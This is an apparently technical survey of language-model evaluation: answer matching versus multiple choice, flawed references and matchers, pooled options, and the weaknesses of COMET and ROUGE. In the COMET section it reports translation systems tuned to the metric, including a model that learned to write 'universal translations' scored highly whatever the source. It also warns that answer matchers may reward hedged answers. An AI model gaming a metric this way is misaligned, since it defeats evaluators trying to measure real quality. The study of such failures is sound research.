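Only some of these changes in rank were statistically significant. With 126 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so models with similar scores can trade places by chance. The ranking did not change at all in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where researchers asked six chatbots one day's news questions both with five options and with none. This held over 850 paired items, whichever of three models graded the free answers. However, there are fewer chances for a swap among six systems than among 17.

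Answer matching cost no more on average than multiple choice in which the model writes out its reasoning, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. Models wrote longer responses when they saw the options. They typically solved the problem first and, if their result wasn't on the list, tried again or went through the options one at a time. The matcher adds little to the cost because comparing two answers takes far fewer tokens than solving the problem. Letter scoring is still far cheaper than either method.

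### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Others can be understood alone but require comparing the options, as on ARC. In the hand grading, the filters removed more than half of the questions and shifted the balance towards science and engineering, with law, psychology and history losing the most. A free-form version of MMLU-Pro therefore tests a narrower range of subjects than the original, and comparing a model's scores on the two versions would mix the effect of the new format with the effect of the different questions.

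Rewriting can make some questions usable without their options. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had four models vote on which items from six benchmarks could work in other formats and kept 11,842. Models then rewrote each item as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. Human annotators judged that 97.8% of a sample kept the original meaning but only 91.7% kept the original answer, so about one rewrite in twelve would have a faulty reference answer.

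On the rewritten questions, a correct answer in one format is also weak evidence of a correct answer in another. GLM4-9B, an open model, answered only 12.1% of the items correctly in all four formats, which is a strict requirement. Training on several formats raised the figure to 19.6%.

### Reference answers that are too narrow

A matcher marks a correct answer wrong if the reference doesn't include it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens on EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five AI systems to trivia and search questions. EVOUNA's labels depend on agreement with a list of references. Annotators checked 400 of 998 sampled answers by looking up the facts. Feng, Zhang and Chen estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA labels incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those it labels correct are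 wrong.

In the researchers' earlier development data of 624 answers, a model that judged answers only against the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mainly because the lists of references were incomplete. References also go out of date, for example when the holder of an office or record changes.

Feng and colleagues accept an answer that matches the reference and consult other evidence when it doesn't. Their program, FactForm, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer under test can't influence the search, and a model then fills in a fixed form. This reduced the average error on correct answers from 0.198, for the best judge with references alone, to 0.082, but raised the average error on incorrect answers from 0.027 to 0.073. The method rejects fewer right answers but accepts more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the references are as incomplete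 as EVOUNA's.

Chandak and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only questions with one right answer. For other questions, the test writer has to list every distinct correct answer. That is impossible for some tasks, such as drawing a network in which the shortest path has a given length, even though checking the path in any one network is easy. Chandak and colleagues also rule out answer matching for translation, summarisation, proofs and code.

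### Matchers that don't follow the reference

Matchers can fail in a way that a human grader probably wouldn't. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models to mark responses strictly by the reference they were given. Half the responses agreed with the reference and half did not, so a model that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time. These are accuracies in percent on SciQ, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type from another question:

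| Matcher | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The models mostly went wrong by rejecting responses that agreed with the false reference. When the false reference matched the model's own answer, its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on their own knowledge. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

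Few benchmarks contain references as absurd as these, and accuracy usually fell less when the false answer was plausible. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where the matcher may strongly favor a wrong answer over the correct reference. GPT-5's results suggest that the best recent models mostly avoid this error, and Qwen3's results suggest that reasoning helps. A small, cheap matcher without reasoning needs to be checked before anyone relies on it for surprising facts.

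Ordinary reference answers seem to cause few problems. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference answer and marked each free-form answer by their majority vote. These marks agreed with the human majority on 95.3% of the 200 responses that people had also marked.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model can exploit the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers. Their instructions to the matcher allow a response to contain more than the reference answer does, which may reward hedging. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a model that does well only under answer matching can be treated with suspicion.

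### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) share much of this criticism in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* By their count, multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimate that only 7.2% of requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. They recommend open questions with short answers and questions where the model picks an option and explains why.

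But they would keep multiple choice as well. It is cheap and objective to score, and choosing between given answers is a useful skill in itself, for example when a model ranks search results. Some of its faults lie in the format itself, such as the demand for one best answer even on subjective questions, and the open questions and explanations are meant to address those. Other faults come from badly made tests, and for these they borrow remedies from educational testing:

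- **Rules for writing questions**, such as making the wrong options plausible and similar in form to the right one.
- **Scoring that discourages guessing.** With four options, a test can give one point for a right answer, take off a third of a point for a wrong one and allow the model to abstain. A random guess then earns nothing on average.
- **Paired questions** with the same options and different answers, like those about aerosols and moisture.
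- **Item Response Theory**, which estimates the ability of each model together with the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A question that only the best model answers correctly is probably hard. One that only the worst model answers correctly probably contains an error, although both have the same success rate.

*BenchMarker*, by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), automates some of this. It uses language models to check whether each question appears online, has options that contain a shortcut, or breaks any of 19 writing rules from education research. The researchers ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

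Their definition of a shortcut is narrower than Chandak and colleagues'. A question has a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the right option without seeing the question, and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models found the right option 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. The 6% may be too low, because 47% of the TruthfulQA questions appeared online. A model that remembers a question from training can infer it perfectly, and the software then finds no shortcut.

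Writing errors had the clearest effect on scores. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two writing rules and 83% on the others. Removing the faulty questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, while removing questions with shortcuts changed no ranks. Part of the shift may come from a different mix of questions, since every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules and was removed.

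Some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty probably comes from errors in its options. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model, and average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63%. But *BenchMarker* flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions, up from 7%, and supposedly wrong options that are actually right in 22%, up from 10%. For example, one question about how much an atomic number changes has "zero" as the right answer and "does not change" as a wrong one.

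Repairs are hard to automate. When the researchers asked three models to fix the flagged TruthfulQA questions, the share that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had new errors. The software's percentages are estimates, because its labels agree only moderately with people's. With the best single model, Cohen's kappa was 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors.

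### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make old tests harder without writing anything new. They take several questions about the same text, image or topic, combine all their options into one list, and ask the model to assign an answer to each question, using no option twice. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20. A random guess gets all five right with a probability of

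$$\frac{15!}{20!} = \frac{1}{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

compared with about one in a thousand for five separate questions. A model that recognises each right answer should lose nothing, provided that no other option in the list also fits. The researchers call the accuracy a model does lose its elimination credit, because it may have earned those points by ruling out the few wrong options beside each question.

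| Model | MMLU-Pro, separate | MMLU-Pro, pooled | GPQA, separate | GPQA, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.5 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 23.4 |

The strongest model loses about one point on MMLU-Pro, while Gemma 4 26B loses nearly 21, which drops it from fourth to sixth among 11 models. The rankings stay similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on MMLU-Pro and 0.94 on GPQA.

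To test whether a long list of options is harder simply because it is long, the researchers kept the length the same but replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. On QuALITY, a reading test, every text model then scored at least as well as with separate questions, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. They also checked QuALITY for options that fit more than one question and flagged 7.5% of the questions.

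Pooling also makes it easy to test whether a model will reject every option when none is right. The researchers deleted two of the five right answers from each QuALITY list and allowed the reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an answer for 87% to 100% of the questions whose right answer was missing.

All these models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and reasoning might change the losses. Pooling also removes only some of the clues. On QuALITY, 82% to 97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, although Qwen2.5-7B got only 47% of the questions right. Models can evidently match options to their question, and any oddity that marks the right one remains. The right answer is still on the list, so a pooled score can't show whether a model could have written it.

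## Translation scored with COMET

Multiple choice works when a question writer can list the right answer beside some wrong ones, which is rarely possible in translation. Most sentences have many good translations, and the bad ones vary in how bad they are. One may get a date wrong, while another is accurate but stiff. An evaluator could show a model four translations and ask for the best, but that would measure how well the model judges translations, while users want it to write them. Scoring the probability of a reference translation would bring back the competition between wordings that lowered the score of "whirlpool bath". Answer matching doesn't fit either, because it gives only zero or one and most translations deserve something in between.

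A good score on Belebele, the multilingual reading test on which letters and written answers mostly agreed, is weak evidence that a model writes a language well. Its passages come from FLORES, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages, so an evaluator can ask a model a question about an Icelandic passage and also have it translate the same passage. The two scores may well rise together across models, if only because stronger models tend to be better at both tasks. But a model can often answer the question from the gist of the passage, and it replies with a letter. To translate into Icelandic, it has to get the ending of every word right. A good Belebele score is probably better evidence for translation out of the language, which also starts with understanding the text.

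So evaluators have to score the translated text itself. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) pays people to rate competing systems' output, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics day to day. COMET is the most popular family of these metrics.

### How COMET produces a score

Older metrics count what a translation shares with a reference: BLEU counts sequences of words, while chrF counts sequences of characters and so gives some credit when only a word's ending differs. Both penalise a good translation that uses synonyms. COMET is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give. It works in three steps:

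1. A multilingual encoder turns the source text, the translation and the reference into embeddings (lists of numbers). The encoder in COMET-22, the default version, is XLM-RoBERTa, which its developers had already trained on text in about 100 languages.
2. The program compares the embeddings position by position, by subtracting and multiplying, and joins everything into one long list.
3. A regression layer, which is a small network, turns that list into a single number, roughly between 0 and 1.

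Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, write out the version that uses only the source $s$ and the translation $t$. With $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ as their embeddings, the score is

$$f(s,t) = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\langle \mathbf{s},\ \mathbf{t},\ |\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{t}|,\ \mathbf{s} * \mathbf{t} \rangle\big)$$

where MLP is the regression layer and $*$ multiplies the numbers in matching positions. Real embeddings have about a thousand numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. If the source is (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and the translation is (0.7, −0.1, −0.4), the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the products are 0.56, 0.02 and −0.20. The two texts disagree in the third position, and the regression layer has to have learned how much a disagreement there should lower the score.

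It learns this from people. For several years WMT raters gave each translation a number from 0 to 100, and the ratings for COMET-22 come mostly from the conferences of 2017 to 2019. Training adjusts both the encoder and the regression layer to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,t_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the human rating of translation $i$, on the same scale as the score.

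The reference-free version of COMET is trained and used without a reference translation. This approach, called quality estimation, can score translations of texts that nobody has translated before. The best-known example is CometKiwi, which feeds the source and the translation into the encoder together. Leaving out the reference makes the scores less accurate. Züfle and colleagues trained comparable models of both kinds and tested them on WMT data from 2024. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.245 with a reference and 0.105 without one. Giving the reference-free model a second translation of the same source to compare with raised its correlation to 0.160.

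### Empty files and the wrong language

A metric that learned from ratings of real translations may behave oddly on anything else. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested this with the 2023 output of Online-A, an online translation system in the WMT competition. They scored it with COMET-22, then replaced it with three kinds of useless output:

| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
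|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-A | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Fluent sentences on other subjects | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| The same sentences with the words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

Under the rating guidelines, an empty translation should get zero. COMET's training data probably contained none, so it could not have learned this. For most language pairs, an empty translation scored higher than the real translation of the same sentence in about 0.25% of cases.

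This matters for systems that sometimes return nothing. If a system translates 95% of its German sentences with an average score of 0.85 and leaves 5% blank, its overall COMET score is about 0.824. Scoring the blank lines as zero would lower this to 0.808.

A translation into the wrong language can do better still. Zouhar and colleagues took Online-A's translations of the same English texts into three languages and swapped them:

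| Output | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Ukrainian output is useless to someone who asked for Russian, but it scored 0.797 with COMET, almost the same as Online-A's real translations from Chinese to English. This is probably because a multilingual encoder gives similar embeddings to texts with the same meaning in different languages. CometKiwi is even less able to detect the wrong language, because it uses no reference and nothing else in its input shows which language the user wanted.

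The same failure occurred in the WMT competition of 2025. Some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and the automatic scores that decided which systems went on to human evaluation did not detect this. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested how well each metric identified translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric flags most of the failures and little else. On Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, Anthropic's Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%.

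COMET-22 scored 79% on Egyptian Arabic, but a control metric that processed only the English source, not the translation, scored 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were failures that a metric can score well by flagging nearly all of them. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each metric after seeing the human ratings, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

### The same translations with a different setup

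COMET scores also depend on which version of the software is installed. Installing COMET under Python 3.7, which is outdated, gives version 1.1.2 of the package with no warning. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same translations with the same COMET model in this version and in version 2.2.2. The old version's score was too high for English to Chinese (0.911 instead of 0.862) and too low for English to German (0.796 instead of 0.837). A researcher who copied the old Chinese score from a paper and compared it with a new one would see a gap of about 0.05 between identical translations.

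Numerical precision can do more damage. To save memory and time, developers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits. Sixteen bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference to COMET, and on a graphics card the English-to-German run took 55 seconds instead of 113. Eight-bit computation on an ordinary processor was a different matter. The table gives the average score and the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs of systems that COMET puts in the same order as human raters do:

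| Language pair | Score, 32-bit | Score, 8-bit | Pairwise accuracy, 32-bit | Pairwise accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.885 | 0.385 |
| German to English | 0.841 | 0.860 | 0.901 | 0.516 |
| English to Chinese | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.608 |
| Chinese to English | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.475 |

For English to German, the eight-bit version ranks the systems worse than chance, but the average score rises, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

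COMET scores also depend on the reference translation. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the official German reference with a heavily paraphrased one, the scores fell sharply, but the systems' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.98). COMET's ranking is therefore fairly reliable when every system is scored against the same reference, but its absolute scores mean little outside that test.

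Readers often can't tell which setup a paper used. Zouhar and colleagues searched 417 papers that cited COMET, and 50 of them reported scores without naming the COMET model that produced them.

### Why scores for two language pairs don't compare

A COMET score of 0.85 for German and 0.75 for Icelandic doesn't show that the German translations are better, because COMET is trained on human ratings that differ a lot between language pairs. In WMT data up to 2023, the average rating was 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali and 0.51 for German to Czech. Part of that difference reflects which systems happened to enter in which year. A model trained on such data can learn which language pairs usually get high or low ratings, so its scores can reflect the language pair as well as the quality of the translation.

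Zouhar and colleagues tested this by retraining COMET after removing a quarter of the ratings for one language pair, either the lowest or the highest. They then scored the same translations with every version:

| Ratings removed from training | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter, German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Highest quarter, German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
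| Lowest quarter, Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter, Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

In the last two rows, the Chinese translations score 0.789 or 0.751, depending only on which ratings the model was trained on. Changing the Chinese ratings also changed the German scores, in no regular way.

The bias can also come from features other than language. In another experiment, the researchers put the year of the competition in front of every translation during training. Systems had earned higher ratings in 2021 than in 2019. The researchers then found that the same test set scored 0.737 when every translation was labelled "2019" and 0.749 when every translation was labelled "2021". Real translations don't come with year labels, but a subject area or style could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

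Averages over many languages have the same problem. One language pair with an unusually low score can decide which of two models has the better average, and a gain from 0.60 to 0.65 may not mean as much as one from 0.80 to 0.85. The average also depends on which languages are included. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found that differences between languages account for most of the variation in multilingual averages. In their question-answering test, four models' scores varied between languages with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, while repeated runs and resampled questions added only about one point. An average over ten languages is therefore a fairly uncertain estimate of how a model would do on ten others.

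### Agreement with human rankings

None of this rules out COMET for its main use, ranking systems on one test with one setup. The case for it looked settled in 2022. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) reported in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, whose subtitle includes "Stop Using BLEU", that neural metrics were better and more robust.

The 2025 results were surprising. Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of metrics with human ratings on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references. The first column of figures gives the average pairwise accuracy for whole systems. The second gives a similar accuracy for pairs of translations of the same passage, counting ties. All figures are percentages.

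| Metric | What it uses | Systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge, no reference | 84.9 | 48.9 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with reference | 84.6 | 54.9 |
| Claude 4 | language model as judge, no reference | 83.9 | 35.2 |
| YiSi-1 | embeddings of words in translation and reference | 79.5 | 55.8 |
| chrF | shared characters | 78.3 | 55.4 |
| BLEU | shared words | 76.7 | 54.3 |
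| MetricX-25-Ref | Google's Gemma 3, trained on human ratings | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| COMET-22 | as described above, with reference | 70.1 | 53.9 |
| Sentinel-cand | the translation alone | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| CometKiwi | source and translation | 51.5 | 48.4 |

COMET ranked systems less accurately than BLEU did, the metric it was supposed to replace. CometKiwi did little better than chance, and worse than Sentinel-cand, a control that isn't given the source text, so its scores can't reflect whether the translation has the right meaning. General-purpose language models with a simple prompt ranked systems most accurately.

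The language models did worse than counting characters on single passages. This may be because a judge tends to give round numbers, so many pairs of translations tie. A control that gives every translation of a passage the same score got only 19.3% on this measure, so ties lower the result a lot. A single passage's score is also weak evidence of quality when it comes from a person or from COMET. Zouhar and colleagues put the rank correlation between two annotators on single passages at about 0.3, and COMET's correlation with human ratings in their 2023 data was between 0.27 and 0.30 for three of the four language pairs.

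One entry, from a team at the University of Amsterdam, used a Gemma model trained so that its average likelihood per token would track translation quality, and took that likelihood directly as the score. It got 46.8% on systems and 46.4% on passages. The same model was also an entry in the translation competition, so it was grading its own translations along with others, which probably hurt its results.

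Lavie and colleagues don't fully explain why the simple metrics did so well. The organisers had chosen hard texts in long passages and added languages new to the competition, while COMET-22 was trained on older and easier material. The quality of the references also mattered. Human judges ranked the human reference alone in first place in five language pairs, and in the middle or lower in three others. From the first group to the second, chrF's agreement with human judgements of whole systems fell by 15 points, COMET's by 4 and GPT-4.1's by 3. Some of the weaker language-model judges, which use no reference, gained up to 20 points. So chrF is a good metric when the reference is excellent, and COMET depends less on the quality of the reference.

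WMT (2026) covers 21 language pairs, including English to Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Its references are either machine translations corrected by people or translations generated and selected automatically, whereas in 2025 professionals translated from scratch. A reference made by correcting one system's output will tend to share more words with that system's translations, which could distort BLEU and chrF in particular. In a new subtask, systems must produce error-free translations that a publisher could use without checking.

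Entrants have moved towards using language models as judges. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and prompt it for a score without a list of errors. They developed the prompt on older WMT data for two language pairs, keeping only versions that were better at telling good translations from bad than CometKiwi and xCOMET, a COMET model that also marks where the errors are. When two setups did about equally well, they chose the cheaper one. They wrote before the official results and acknowledged that one setup may not suit all 21 language pairs.

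### Systems that choose their output with the metric

COMET did poorly in 2025 partly because some of the competing systems had used COMET or its relatives. A developer can filter training data with COMET, or train the translation model to raise its COMET score. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, have it write many candidate translations of each sentence, and keep the one with the highest reference-free score. Another way to choose, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores each candidate using all the others as references and keeps the one with the best average.

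Both ways of choosing probably improve the translations somewhat, because COMET scores contain information about quality. But both also favor translations that COMET overrates. Suppose a human rater would find eight candidates equally good, but random error spreads their COMET scores between 0.77 and 0.83. The system always outputs the one scored 0.83, so its average is well above that of a system that writes only one translation, though a reader would see no difference.

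To measure the effect of tuning, Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They used a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each difference is. COMET-22 rose from 70.9% to 77.0% while chrF stayed at about 79%, so the gap between them shrank from 8 points to less than 2. Most of COMET-22's deficit in ranking systems therefore came from the tuned ones, and the remaining gap matters little. The reference-free version, CometKiwi, rose only from 52.6% to 55.1%, so tuning is not its main problem.

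Other learned metrics also improved, some by more than COMET did. Sentinel-cand gained 11 points. A different learned metric may therefore be an unreliable check on a system tuned with COMET, because many of these metrics use the same encoder and WMT ratings and seem to share some errors.

In an extreme case cited by Zouhar and colleagues, a model trained to raise its COMET score began to write "universal translations", texts that COMET rates highly whatever the source sentence is. They also point to the 2024 competition, where a system from Unbabel, the company that developed COMET, used minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system led on every automatic metric but was much less dominant with human raters.

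When the organisers published automatic rankings ahead of the human ones in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that the automatic rankings might favour systems that re-rank their candidates, and said that the human ranking would replace them. Some teams have looked for other ways to choose among candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a round-robin vote between candidates, and reports that it agrees with human judgements much better than the usual selection by quality metrics.

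### Strong systems and rare languages

COMET is least helpful when all the systems are good. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) compared 20 models on translation between Japanese and English. COMET-22 gave the top six scores between 0.87 and 0.89, and CometKiwi gave them 0.66 to 0.68. The paper's own method spreads the same six from 8.8 to 9.9 on a ten-point scale. It uses a language model to compare the tested model's translations of 70 texts with those of 20 fixed models, which takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about seven dollars per model tested.

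The wider spread doesn't prove that the new method is more accurate, because it depends on the formula that turns wins into a ten-point score. COMET could still rank the models correctly even though its scores fall in a narrow range. The design also favours Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Flash both judged the translations and wrote the references for COMET. That model came second of the 20, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers say that the judge's verdicts were comparable with those of bilingual native speakers on some of the texts, but give no figures. Their practical advice is still sensible. They recommend COMET for checking large amounts of text for serious failures, and direct comparison of translations for choosing between two good models.

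Evidence on how well COMET works for languages with little training data is mixed. Lavie and colleagues list poor agreement with human judgements in such languages among the main weaknesses of current metrics. But *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that COMET and MetricX agreed with human judgements clearly better than chrF did, although neither was trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. For translation from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with human judgements was close to random. Esperanto may be an easy case because it takes much of its vocabulary from European languages that are well represented in the encoder's training data, so these results are no guide to how well the metrics work for Maasai or Northern Sámi.

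Switching to a language-model judge may not solve this. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, had ten models score answers to general requests in seven languages. The models' scores usually correlated less with the benchmark's in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu than in English, French and German. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.71 in English and 0.49 in Telugu. The task wasn't translation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

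It is hard to check a metric without people who can rate the translations, and Garland and Berger had no speaker of Northern Sámi. Instead, they took 2,000 passages, damaged half of them with random punctuation errors, missing words and stray insertions, and tested whether their judge could tell the halves apart. They acknowledge that this is far from a real test. Real mistranslations are often fluent, so a judge that detects a stray English phrase may still miss them.

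### What a sound comparison requires

With these weaknesses in mind, a COMET comparison between two translation systems can still be worth having if the evaluator takes some precautions:

- **Score both systems in one run.** Use the same COMET model, package version, references and 16-bit or 32-bit precision, and don't copy a rival's score from a paper. Zouhar and colleagues released a small tool, sacreCOMET, that prints the setup in one line for authors to include.
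- **Set failed outputs to zero before averaging.** This means empty lines and text in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend a language-identification program and a string metric such as chrF as alarms. The Serbian result suggests that chrF alone is not enough. A simple check of the alphabet would have found the Latin letters, but Egyptian and standard Arabic share a script, so somebody who reads the language should look at a sample.
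- **Stay within one language pair.** For several pairs, report each score and the number of pairs on which each system wins, and treat an average as a rough guide.
- **Ask whether people would notice the difference.** Lavie and colleagues estimated that a COMET-22 gap of 0.017 gives an 80% chance that human raters also see a significant difference. For CometKiwi the gap has to be 0.048.
- **Say whether a metric helped to build the system.** If COMET filtered the data, served as a training reward or chose the output, its score for that system is no longer independent evidence. Metrics of a different kind help, and human ratings help more.

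With enough sentences, almost any difference in scores becomes statistically significant, so a statistical test alone can mislead. In the 2025 data, a COMET-22 gap of 0.004 was usually enough for significance, about a quarter of the 0.017 that human raters needed. The 0.017 is pooled from 14 language pairs, so it may be too small for some and too large for others, but it is still a useful yardstick for the errors above. Eight-bit computation raised the English-to-German score by 0.030 and the old software raised the English-to-Chinese score by 0.049, so either could make a system look clearly better than an equally good one.

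## Question answering scored with ROUGE

Unlike COMET, which must be trained on human ratings, ROUGE needs only a reference text and a rule for counting shared words. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 to score automatic summaries. In a typical test of that time, a system condensed about ten news articles into 100 words, and a program compared the result with summaries that people had written. Evaluating question answering also involves comparing generated text with human text, so researchers began to use ROUGE there too. But an answer can be much shorter than a summary, and a single wrong word can make it false.

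### Shared words and shared order

ROUGE-1 counts the words that an answer $x$ has in common with a reference $y$. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that match, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared}}{|x|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared}}{|y|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared}}{|x| + |y|}$$

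where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the numbers of words. ROUGE-L also takes account of word order. It replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{LCS}(x, y)}{|x| + |y|}$$

Suppose the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The wrong answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" shares five of its six words with the reference, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 10/12, or 0.83. The right answer "Canberra" shares one word, and its ROUGE-L is 2/7, or 0.29.

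*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) defines two older measures that are common in question answering, exact match and token F1. Exact match gives one point if the answer is identical to one on the reference list and zero otherwise. Token F1 uses the same formula as ROUGE-1. Before computing either, the program lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles, so the reference becomes "canberra is capital of australia".

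| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Canberra | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Exact match gives no credit to any of the three answers, including the two correct ones. The other measures all rank the wrong answer, "Sydney", above "Canberra", and ROUGE-L also ranks it above a complete and correct sentence.

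Shortening the reference to "Canberra" solves half of the problem. The sentence about Sydney then scores zero on every measure, but "Canberra is the capital of Australia" now scores only 0.29 on ROUGE-L. Researchers commonly count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.3. With a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words that contains the reference word scores $2/(n+1)$, so it passes with five words and fails with six.

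### TruthfulQA: one set of questions, several scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is useful for comparing scoring methods because it has a generative version and a probability version built from the same questions. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 437 of them by testing questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right. Each question has a list of true reference answers and a list of false ones.

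In the main version, the model writes a sentence and a person judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is true but usually uninformative.

The probability version applies option-text scoring to the reference answers. There are two ways to turn their likelihoods into a score, and the documentation of EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* test labels them MC1 (one correct answer) and MC2 (several). MC1 compares one true answer $t^*$ with four or five false ones and gives a point if the true one is the most probable:

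$$\text{MC1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(t^* \mid q) > P(f \mid q) \text{ for every false answer } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MC2 uses both full lists, $T$ for the true answers and $F$ for the false ones, and measures the true answers' share of the total probability:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} P(t \mid q)}{\sum_{t \in T} P(t \mid q) + \sum_{f \in F} P(f \mid q)}$$

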